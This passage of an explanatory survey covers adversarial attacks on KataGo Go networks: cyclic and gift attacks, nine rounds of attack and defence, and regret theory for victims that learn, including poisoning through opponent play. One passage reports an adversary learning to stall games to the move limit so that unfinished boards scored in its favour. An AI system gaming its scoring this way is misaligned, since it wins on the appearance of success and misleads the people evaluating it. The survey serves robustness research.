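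The defence worked well against the original cyclic adversary. At 32 visits, the May 2023 network won all 50 test games against it. Even without search, the network lost 119 of 2,050 games. The same adversary had won 97% of its games against the 2022 KataGo network at 4,096 visits.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's responses to two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. In a few channels of one layer, retraining had changed the response to the complete ring in much the same way as breaking the ring did, so the network had apparently learned something specific to rings.

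What it learned did not carry over to slightly different rings. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40. Tseng and colleagues later attacked two newer networks, which had practised on cyclic positions for more than twice as long:

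| KataGo network | Adaptive attack | Extra training, GPU-days | Victim's visits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 1,155 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 1,155 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 1,098 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 1,098 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 293 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 293 | 65,536 | 56% |

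The extra training is the additional compute used to train each adversary from an earlier one. Including the training of its predecessors, the adversary in the last two rows took 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

The researchers trained the cyclic adversary for the December 2023 network over several months, repeatedly replacing its opponent with newer KataGo networks. They used 17 in all, released between August and December. KataGo was being trained on cyclic positions throughout, but the adversary still beat every network of that architecture until the developers added positions from the adversary's games to the training in February 2024.

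Those examples were very effective against the attacks they came from. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's fell from 91% to 0% over 200 games at 512 visits. These two tests were not enough to show that the problem was solved. Tseng and colleagues then trained a cyclic adversary that captures larger, longer rings for 293 GPU-days, or about three days on a hundred V100s, and it won most of its games at 65,536 visits. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped.

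That adversary also did better than expected against the older December 2023 network. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of games, compared with 27% for an earlier adversary trained for 1,098 GPU-days against networks from that period. The December network was therefore weaker than the 27% had suggested. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversary had settled by chance on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve, and that its long sequence of opponents had slowed it down.

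### A weakness that has nothing to do with rings

Most of the new attacks were variants of the old one, partly because they started from an adversary that already captured rings. For the gift attack, the researchers instead started from an early checkpoint of the original cyclic adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings, in the hope of encouraging exploration.

After KataGo gives stones away, the superko rule stops it from recapturing, because the rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. A dead group of the adversary's stones then comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Giving the stones away wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule. In one game described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, play looks normal for the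 first hundred moves or so and KataGo takes an early lead.

The gift adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a level of search at which the researchers estimate KataGo is superhuman. The attack gets much weaker with more search, so it is less of a practical threat than the cyclic attacks. But it shows that a year of training against cyclic attacks had left at least one unrelated weakness, which more testing with cyclic attacks would not have found.

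Finding a successful attack on the retrained victim took more than rerunning the old one. Partway through training, the adversary learned to prolong games with long fights over single stones until they reached the move limit. The training program then scored the unfinished board, and the researchers worried that the adversary might be winning games it would have lost if play had continued. They began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which reduced the share of such games from 59% to 22%. They then penalized these games more heavily than ordinary losses, and the stalling stopped. An attacker who gave up before making these changes might have wrongly reported that the defence had held.

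### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers reacted to attacks as other people found them. Tseng and colleagues also tried doing the whole thing themselves, in the hope of using up the possible attacks. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and went through these steps nine times:

1. Train the victim further. In 18% of its games it plays a frozen copy of the latest adversary, and in the rest it plays itself so that it doesn't forget ordinary Go.
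2. Stop when the victim's win rate against that adversary levels off, and freeze the victim.
3. Train the adversary further against the frozen victim, doubling the victim's visits whenever the adversary wins often enough.
4. Stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used its share of compute.

A self-play game produces twice as much training data as a game against the adversary, because the victim learns from both sides' moves. Games against the adversary therefore made up about 10% of the data, far more than in KataGo's own training. In these games, the victim played with 300 visits and the adversary with 600, so that both used roughly equal amounts of compute.

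| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most victim visits in attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The attacker moved last, since no victim trained against the ninth adversary.

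All nine adversaries won by capturing rings. They differed mainly in the stones they placed inside the ring, from a very large group in the second round to a small diamond of four stones in the ninth. A person who can answer one of these attacks can almost certainly answer them all, but the victims had to learn each one separately.

Retraining against a single opponent can make a victim forget how to beat earlier opponents, as happened to the first robot runner. The Go victims avoided this because all the games from earlier rounds stayed in their training data, so each victim could still beat every earlier adversary. The researchers had not planned this, but it probably helped a lot.

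The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their victims at 16 visits or more. If the project had ended after round 8, its last adaptive attack would have failed and its last victim would have seemed robust. But the ninth adversary beat all nine victims, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first strategy that partly worked.

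### How the final victim held up

With a reasonable amount of search, the final victim lost only a low single-digit percentage of games against attacks it had trained on. With only 8 visits, it lost about a quarter of its games to the eighth adversary, the one it had just trained against.

The researchers then tested the final victim against three adversaries it had not faced in training. One came from the ninth and last attack round. The other two were new attacks by someone with access to public KataGo networks and the final victim, but not the eight victims in between. One of these started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary, and the other started from the finished cyclic adversary.

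| Adversary | Share of the victim's compute | Victim's visits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last adversary | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Last adversary | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Fresh, from the early checkpoint | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Fresh, from the early checkpoint | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Fresh, from the cyclic adversary | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| Fresh, from the cyclic adversary | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |

Tseng and colleagues count compute cumulatively for both sides. The final victim's 28,296 GPU-days include training the 2022 network and all the adversaries used in its retraining. The last adversary's 7,337 GPU-days include all its predecessors; its final round took only 1,005, or less than 4% of the victim's total. These shares are not directly comparable with the 14% that Wang and colleagues reported for the original cyclic adversary, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute behind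 the 2022 network, which would reduce that figure to 10%.

At 4,096 visits, the last adversary won 59% of games and the fresh ones only 4% or 5%. Access to the system's intermediate versions may have helped the last adversary, but it also had three to five times as much training compute, so the gap doesn't show that an owner can defend a system by keeping those versions private. The attack on the May 2024 network is some evidence against that defence, since that adversary practised only on the finished network and still did well at high search.

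More training might or might not have made the fresh attacks work. The attack that started from the early checkpoint had stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, but the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. The effect of the starting point is also hard to predict. One adversary that started from the 2022 network's own weights made no progress against that network in 50 million training steps.

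The second fresh adversary shows how easily someone could mistake a change that stops one attack for a working defence. It opens by passing several times. When the adversary plays Black, the victim could win at once by passing too, but one of KataGo's settings prevents this. With the setting off, the victim wins these games. Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting off would have produced a different cyclic attack.

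### Why attacks cost more than defences

Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Most of the difference came from the attack rounds using 14 times as many training steps, since the games themselves took only slightly more compute. A victim in training keeps facing a strategy that beats it until it learns to counter it, while an adversary has to discover a strategy that works.

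The ratio depends on how the researchers ran the attacks. In round 4 they started the adversary against victims that were too strong for it, and they estimate that a better start could have saved 420 GPU-days, which would have lowered the ratio to about 17. They also cut several attack rounds short to stay within their compute budget, and thorough attacks in every round would have raised the ratio.

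The 18-fold difference in compute favours the defender only if other people find the attacks. An owner who waits for an attack to appear and then retrains needs about 31 GPU-days per round on average, but loses games in the meantime. An owner who wants to fix weaknesses before release also has to find the attacks, which takes about 568 GPU-days each. The nine rounds together used about a quarter as much compute as training the 2022 network. Nobody knows how many more rounds it would take to run out of attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works.

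Tseng and colleagues therefore propose finding attacks more efficiently, so that a victim can train against many more of them, or getting victims to generalise better from the attacks they have seen. They also suggest updating the victim while the adversary is still learning, and using other kinds of multi-agent training that might discover strategies like the cyclic attack without a separate attacker.

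Iterated training of this kind also relies on the game being zero-sum. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that in a cooperative task, an adversary rewarded for its partner's failure can sabotage the task. The partner then has nothing to learn, because no policy would have done well. They therefore restrict the adversary to behaviour that would be the best response to some possible partner.

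### Did the defences fail?

All but one of the retrained victims in these experiments lost most of their games to some new adversary, even with enough search to play at a superhuman level. The exception was the May 2023 network, which lost 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. The attackers mostly used a small fraction of the victim's compute, and variants of the existing ring attack were usually enough. An amateur can avoid the mistakes that the victims made, so none of these systems met the researchers' standard of human robustness.

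The other reading is that the defences made attacks take more compute, at least when the victim searches a lot. The best evidence comes from the final victim of the nine rounds. After 1,401 GPU-days, the fresh adversary from the early checkpoint won 4% of games against it at 4,096 visits. The original cyclic adversary, after 1,206 GPU-days, won 94% at the same number of visits against the 2022 network with its defence against early passing. Wang and colleagues also found that each percentage point of win rate took more compute against the May 2023 network than against networks without the defence. They thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make the compute needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive.

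The extra compute used to attack KataGo did not rise steadily as it practised more on cyclic positions. The May 2024 network had practised on them for more than three times as long as the May 2023 network, yet the attack on it took about a quarter as much extra compute and did better at 4,096 visits. This doesn't show that more practice made KataGo easier to attack, because the two networks have different architectures and the attacks used different training settings.

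When the victim used less search, retraining may not have increased the compute needed to attack it. After 500 GPU-days of training, the new adversary won over 60% of games against the final victim at 256 visits. The original cyclic adversary had needed more compute than that to learn to exploit the 2022 network.

Raw win rates at high search can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because any opponent does worse as the victim searches more. Tseng and colleagues allowed for this by playing each victim against a copy of itself that always used 512 visits. If retraining had taught a victim to use search against attacks, extra visits should have helped it at least as much against the adversary as against the copy. The strongest adversaries did better than the copy, so the victims needed more search to beat them than to beat the copy. Extra search worked much better against the gift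 adversary and the fresh adversary from the early checkpoint.

The nine rounds also weakened the victim in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 network wins 66% of its games against the final victim, a gap of about 115 Elo points. For someone who uses a Go program to analyse normal games, that loss could easily outweigh the gain in robustness. KataGo's developers avoided the loss by training on far fewer adversarial positions.

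The first reading is better for judging whether the weakness is gone, because attacks using ring-shaped groups still beat every one of these networks, regardless of how much compute the attacks took. The claim about compute is weaker because it rests on a few training runs that stalled, and the last adversary's 42% at 65,536 visits shows how misleading a stalled run can be. The protection is probably real for an operator who runs the final victim at 4,096 visits or more and faces an attacker with limited compute, but how long it would last is much harder to say.

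The same caution applies to defences that change the network's design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers copes with circular patterns in Go. Tseng and colleagues describe an earlier version of that work as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of positions from the original cyclic attack. A fixed set of positions from an old attack does not show how a network would fare against a newly trained adversary. The transformer-based agent also looked fairly safe on such a test until an adversary trained against it.

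### KataGo's networks in 2026

KataGo has changed a great deal since these attacks. According to its training site, it received a strong new network in March 2026 and a larger one in April, which it then began to use for self-play. The April network, the strongest with a reliable rating, has 40 blocks with 768 channels each, compared with 18 blocks and 384 channels in the May 2024 network that Tseng and colleagues attacked.

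The site lists no results against cyclic or gift attacks. Its ratings come from about two million games between KataGo networks, so they measure strength against ordinary opponents. Tseng and colleagues had already left out the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, because running them would have required extra engineering. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the 2026 networks, so their robustness is unknown.

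Playing the old adversaries against 2026 networks would take little compute, and a high win rate would show that the networks are still vulnerable. A low win rate would mean little, since the May 2024 network passed the same kind of test and then lost to a new adversary trained for 293 GPU-days. The test worth running is to train a new adversary against a 2026 network, though this would probably take more than 293 GPU-days because a larger network needs more compute for every practice game.

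## Victims that learn while they are being attacked

A learning victim updates its policy from the games it plays against the attacker, so the attacker no longer faces a fixed problem. Earlier games were played against older versions of the policy, and the attacker's own play influences how the policy changes. In principle, the attacker can restore a fixed problem by treating the whole series of games as one long game whose state includes everything the victim has learned. That is feasible if the victim keeps a running score for each of a few strategies, but for a Go network the state would include millions of weights.

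A single win rate also becomes hard to interpret. Suppose an adversary wins 90% of its first 1,000 games and 10% of the next 9,000. Its average win rate is 18%, which a steady but weak attack on a frozen victim could also produce. The average doesn't show the early success or the victim's recovery, so a useful report would give the win rate over time and describe how the victim learns.

### Regret and the Hedge rule

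The usual measure of a learner is its regret, the amount by which the best single strategy would have outscored it against the same sequence of opponent moves. Let $x_{i,t}$ be what strategy $i$ would have earned in game $t$, and $g_t$ what the victim earned, averaged over its own random choice. Over $T$ games with $K$ strategies, the regret is

$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{i,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

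*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) calls a learning rule no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than $T$ against every sequence of opponent actions.

In a zero-sum game, low regret protects the victim. Let $v$ be the value of the game to the victim. An optimal mixed strategy averages at least $v$ per game whatever the opponent does, and a mixture can't earn more than the best single strategy in it. Against the moves the opponent actually made over $T$ games, the best single strategy therefore earns at least $vT$. A victim with regret $R_T$ earns at least $vT - R_T$.

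Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, is a simple no-regret rule. The victim gives each strategy the weight $e^{\eta G_i}$, where $G_i$ is what the strategy would have earned so far and $\eta$ is the learning rate, and picks strategies in proportion to their weights. The weights start at 1 and sum to $K$. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that game $t$ multiplies the sum of the weights by at most $e^{\eta g_t + \eta^2/8}$. Write $G$ for the victim's total and $G^*$ for the best strategy's total. The final sum is at least as large as the best strategy's weight, so

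$$e^{\eta G^*} \le K e^{\eta G + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad R_T = G^* - G \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The choice $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, at $\sqrt{T \ln K / 2}$. Dividing by $T$ gives the guarantee per game:

$$\text{victim's average} \ge v - \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}$$

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. With $K = 3$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the shortfall is at most $\sqrt{1.0986/20{,}000} \approx 0.007$ per game, or 74 points in total. This bound holds even if the opponent knows the rule and every earlier choice, as long as it doesn't know the victim's random draw in the current game. The frozen victim that plays rock 40% of the time loses 500 points over 10,000 games to an opponent who always plays paper. Over fewer than about 220 games, however, the guarantee allows a larger loss per game than the frozen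 victim's.

### Why the guarantee is empty for Go

After each game, Hedge requires the payoff that each of the $K$ strategies would have earned. In rock-paper-scissors, the victim can calculate these payoffs from the opponent's choice. In Go, a different policy would have led to a different game, so the victim observes only the payoff of the policy it used.

Some rules work with this limited feedback, but they learn more slowly. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses one called EXP3, whose average shortfall is at most $2H\sqrt{K \ln K / T}$, where $H$ is the largest possible reward in an episode. With $H = 1$ and the same $K$ and $T$ as before, this bound is 0.036, about five times Hedge's.

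The number of strategies is a far bigger obstacle. A deterministic Go policy specifies a move for every position. Even with only two options in each of about $10^{172}$ positions, the number of policies $K$ would be $2^{10^{172}}$, and $\ln K$ would be about $0.7 \times 10^{172}$. The value of the game is 0.5 on this scale, and no victim can average less than zero, so the guarantee rules nothing out until the shortfall drops below 0.5. Hedge takes $2 \ln K$ games to reach that point, which is more than $10^{172}$.

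An operator could instead let the victim choose among a few complete networks. If the victim used EXP3 to choose among nine networks, with only wins and losses as feedback, its average over 10,000 games would come within 0.09 of the best network's. But the best network may also be vulnerable. The last adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained in their nine rounds of attack and defence beat all nine retrained victims, so switching among those victims would not have stopped it.

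Liu and colleagues account for this problem by adding a term to their bound for the performance gap between the best possible policy and the best one in the set. They study attackers who alter what the victim observes, and prove that against such attackers no algorithm can compete with every possible policy while keeping its regret both sublinear in $T$ and polynomial in the size of the problem.

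### What a strategic opponent can gain

Low regret limits what an opponent can gain from a learner in a zero-sum game, but the opponent can still gain something. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) illustrates this with penalty kicks. A goalkeeper who uses Hedge is more likely to dive to the side where the kicker has shot more often. Suppose the keeper saves every shot on the side he dives to and none on the other, and the kicker alternates left and right. After each left kick, the keeper dives left with probability about $1/2 + \eta/4$, so the next kick, to the right, scores slightly more than half the time. That kick makes the left and right counts equal again, and the cycle repeats.

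The kicker gains about $\eta/8$ per kick. Over 10,000 kicks, with the best learning rate for two strategies, this adds up to about 29 extra goals, half the regret bound's maximum of 59. A person would soon notice that the kicks alternate and dive the correct way every time. Hedge can't exploit this pattern because it compares only "always left" with "always right". The keeper could add "dive opposite to the last kick" as a third strategy, but each added pattern increases $K$.

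*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that a whole family of rules that includes Hedge has this weakness. The opponent's gain has two sources, which correspond to the two terms of the regret bound. An opponent who plays a fixed optimal strategy gains while the learner is still trying inferior replies, and this gain is proportional to $1/\eta$. In rock-paper-scissors it is zero, because every reply to perfect play is equally good. An opponent who alternates between strategies gains from the learner's constant adjustments, in proportion to $\eta T$. Lowering the learning rate $\eta$ reduces the second gain but increases the first. The best compromise leaves a total gain proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so the gain per game shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

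An opponent can sometimes exploit a learner even when the learner's records are noisy. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that an opponent who knows the update rule but doesn't see the noise can gain on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, provided the opponent can profit from the learner's average response and estimate it well enough.

Games that are not zero-sum can be much worse for the learner. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare the opponent's earnings with its Stackelberg value, the most it could average by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the other player respond as well as possible. Against any no-regret learner, an opponent can get almost this much per game, as long as the learner has no strategies that are never worth playing. In a zero-sum game it can't get more, except for a total that grows more slowly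 than $T$. In other games it sometimes can, as in this example, where each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's, and $\delta$ is a small positive number:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, $\delta$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose the opponent plays Top for the first half of the games. The learner settles on Left, which earns it a little, and the opponent gets nothing. Then the opponent switches to Bottom, and Left soon loses its small lead. Middle is now the best reply, but it has a large deficit from the first half and needs the whole second half to recover. The learner therefore plays Right for nearly all the remaining games. The opponent earns 2 points in each of these, so it averages about 1 point per game over the whole series. The learner has almost no regret, because no single column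 would have earned it much over the same games.

This works against any learner that favours whichever action has the best total so far, as Hedge does. Deng and colleagues show that a stricter condition, no swap regret, prevents it. A learner meets this condition if it would have gained little by replacing every use of one action with another, such as playing Middle each time it played Right.

The best attack can also be hard to compute. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that outside zero-sum games, no efficient method can always come within a fixed small loss per game of the best attack, unless P = NP. In a zero-sum game, an attacker who always plays the best reply to the learner's current mixed strategy comes within the learner's regret bound of the best attack.

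An attacker therefore has little reason to plan a long deception against a low-regret learner in a zero-sum game. Retraining the adversary whenever the victim changes would work nearly as well, if the attacker could retrain fast enough. A car on a shared road is not in a zero-sum game, so an attacker might benefit from gradually shaping its behaviour. Neither conclusion applies directly to a neural network that learns by gradient descent, because such a network is not guaranteed to have low regret relative to all the policies it could represent.

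### Bui and colleagues' analysis of a changing victim

Bui and colleagues, who trained adversaries with an imitator of the victim, also analyse a victim that isn't fixed. They assume that there is a "true" victim, and that the adversary trains against victims whose move probabilities differ from the true victim's by a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon$ in every state. Let $Y^*$ be the most an adversary can earn against the true victim, and $Y(\epsilon)$ the most it can earn against the hardest victim within that distance. If the reward per step is at most $r_{\max}$ in size, then

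$$|Y(\epsilon) - Y^*| \le \frac{\gamma \sqrt{2 \ln 2}\; r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \sqrt{\epsilon}$$

The bound is very loose for long games. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$. The adversary's total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, so two totals can differ by at most 200. If the victim changes a 50–50 choice to 51–49, the divergence is only about 0.0003 bits, but the bound is already 198. A victim that learns to escape a trap may have to raise its probability of one move from almost 0 to almost 1, a far larger divergence in that state.

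The analysis also leaves out the victim's reactions to the adversary's play, which are what make a learning victim difficult. Both $Y^*$ and $Y(\epsilon)$ assume that the adversary has found the best response to a fixed victim. Bui and colleagues warn that an adversary trained against a victim who always plays rock learns to play paper, then loses every game when the victim switches to scissors. Their measure would miss this failure, because a new best response would win every game against scissors too. They prove the bound but do not test it on a changing victim.

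An attacker can try to keep up with a changing victim by updating its model of the victim. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) applies this to systems that repeatedly choose among options, such as items to recommend, and learn from the results. The attacker sees the inputs and the choices, but not the rewards or the victim's parameters. At regular intervals, it refits its model to a sliding window of recent choices, then uses the model to decide how to alter the victim's inputs. On three datasets, including Yelp and MovieLens, the victims' regret was 2.8 times as high as under earlier attacks. An opponent in Go can't alter inputs, but it could use the same kind of sliding window to predict a victim's moves.

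### Teaching a victim bad habits

A victim that learns from its opponents gives them some control over what it learns. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) describes an early attack by Behzadan and Munir, who altered what a game-playing agent observed during training. The agent learned a policy that always loses, in almost as few training steps as it would have needed to learn to play well.

Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who can influence the victim's training only by controlling the other player. In one of their examples, the victim earns 1 for matching the other player's choice of $a$ or $b$, 0 for failing to match it, and $r$ for doing nothing. The other player normally chooses $a$, so the victim should too. Suppose $r = 0.6$ and the attacker makes the other player choose at random. Choosing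 $a$ or $b$ now earns the victim 0.5 on average, so it learns to do nothing, which loses it 0.4 per game once the other player goes back to normal. If $r = 0.4$, the attacker can't teach the victim to do nothing, because at least one of $a$ and $b$ always earns 0.5 or more on average. In general, it is NP-hard to decide whether an attacker with this power can teach a chosen policy.

In a zero-sum game, the attacker usually loses points while teaching the victim a habit to exploit. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors victim uses Hedge with $\eta = 0.03$, and the attacker plays scissors for 1,000 games. The attacker loses nearly all of them as the victim learns to play rock. The attacker then switches to paper and scores about 95% of the available points in the next 500 games, while scissors' total score in the victim's records slowly catches up with rock's. Over all 1,500 games, the attacker scores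 roughly 500 points, compared with the 750 it would have earned by playing at random.

But the regret guarantee weighs every game equally, while an attacker may care more about some games than others. If the first 1,000 games are casual ones on throwaway accounts and the next 500 are for money, the attack pays well, and the victim would have been safer not learning from the casual games.

Training against unusual opponents can also do harm without any such plan. Gleave and colleagues retrained one of their robot runners against only an adversary, and it lost its ability to beat an ordinary blocker. Bui and colleagues retrained victims against a mixture of old and new opponents, with more success. In three of their four games, the retrained victims improved against the ordinary opponent by 2 to 16 percentage points. In the fourth, Sumo Ants, the victim's win rate against that opponent fell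 from 44% to 33%.

### Defences that react during the attack

The nine rounds of retraining were a slow form of learning under attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest that future work explore stateful defences, which would react sooner, while the adversary was still looking for an exploit. They cite a paper by Chen, Carlini and Wagner on stateful detection, which spots a black-box attack from the history of queries.

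In their own experiments, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, so a victim that started adapting at the first losses might stop a strategy before it became reliable. But an average round of defence would take more than seven hours on a hundred V100s. An adversary that kept moving to new kinds of ring might stay ahead.

A victim could also react by switching between policies, which requires almost no compute. Liu and colleagues build a small set of policies in advance, each useful against some attack that the others handle badly. Once deployed, the victim picks a policy at random before each episode, favouring those that have earned more reward. This is meant to avoid the excessive caution of a single policy built for the worst case. In simulated robot tasks, their method did better than earlier defences both with and without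 an attack.

None of these researchers attacked a strong game-playing agent while it was still learning. Tseng and colleagues attacked only frozen Go agents, and in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the attackers altered a robot's observations instead of playing against it. The results on exploiting no-regret learners are theorems, accompanied by simulations of small games such as rock-paper-scissors.

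A defence that reacts to probing is not triggered while the attacker practises on a private copy of the victim. However, as the deployed victim learns from other games, the copy becomes less useful if that learning affects the weakness the adversary exploits.
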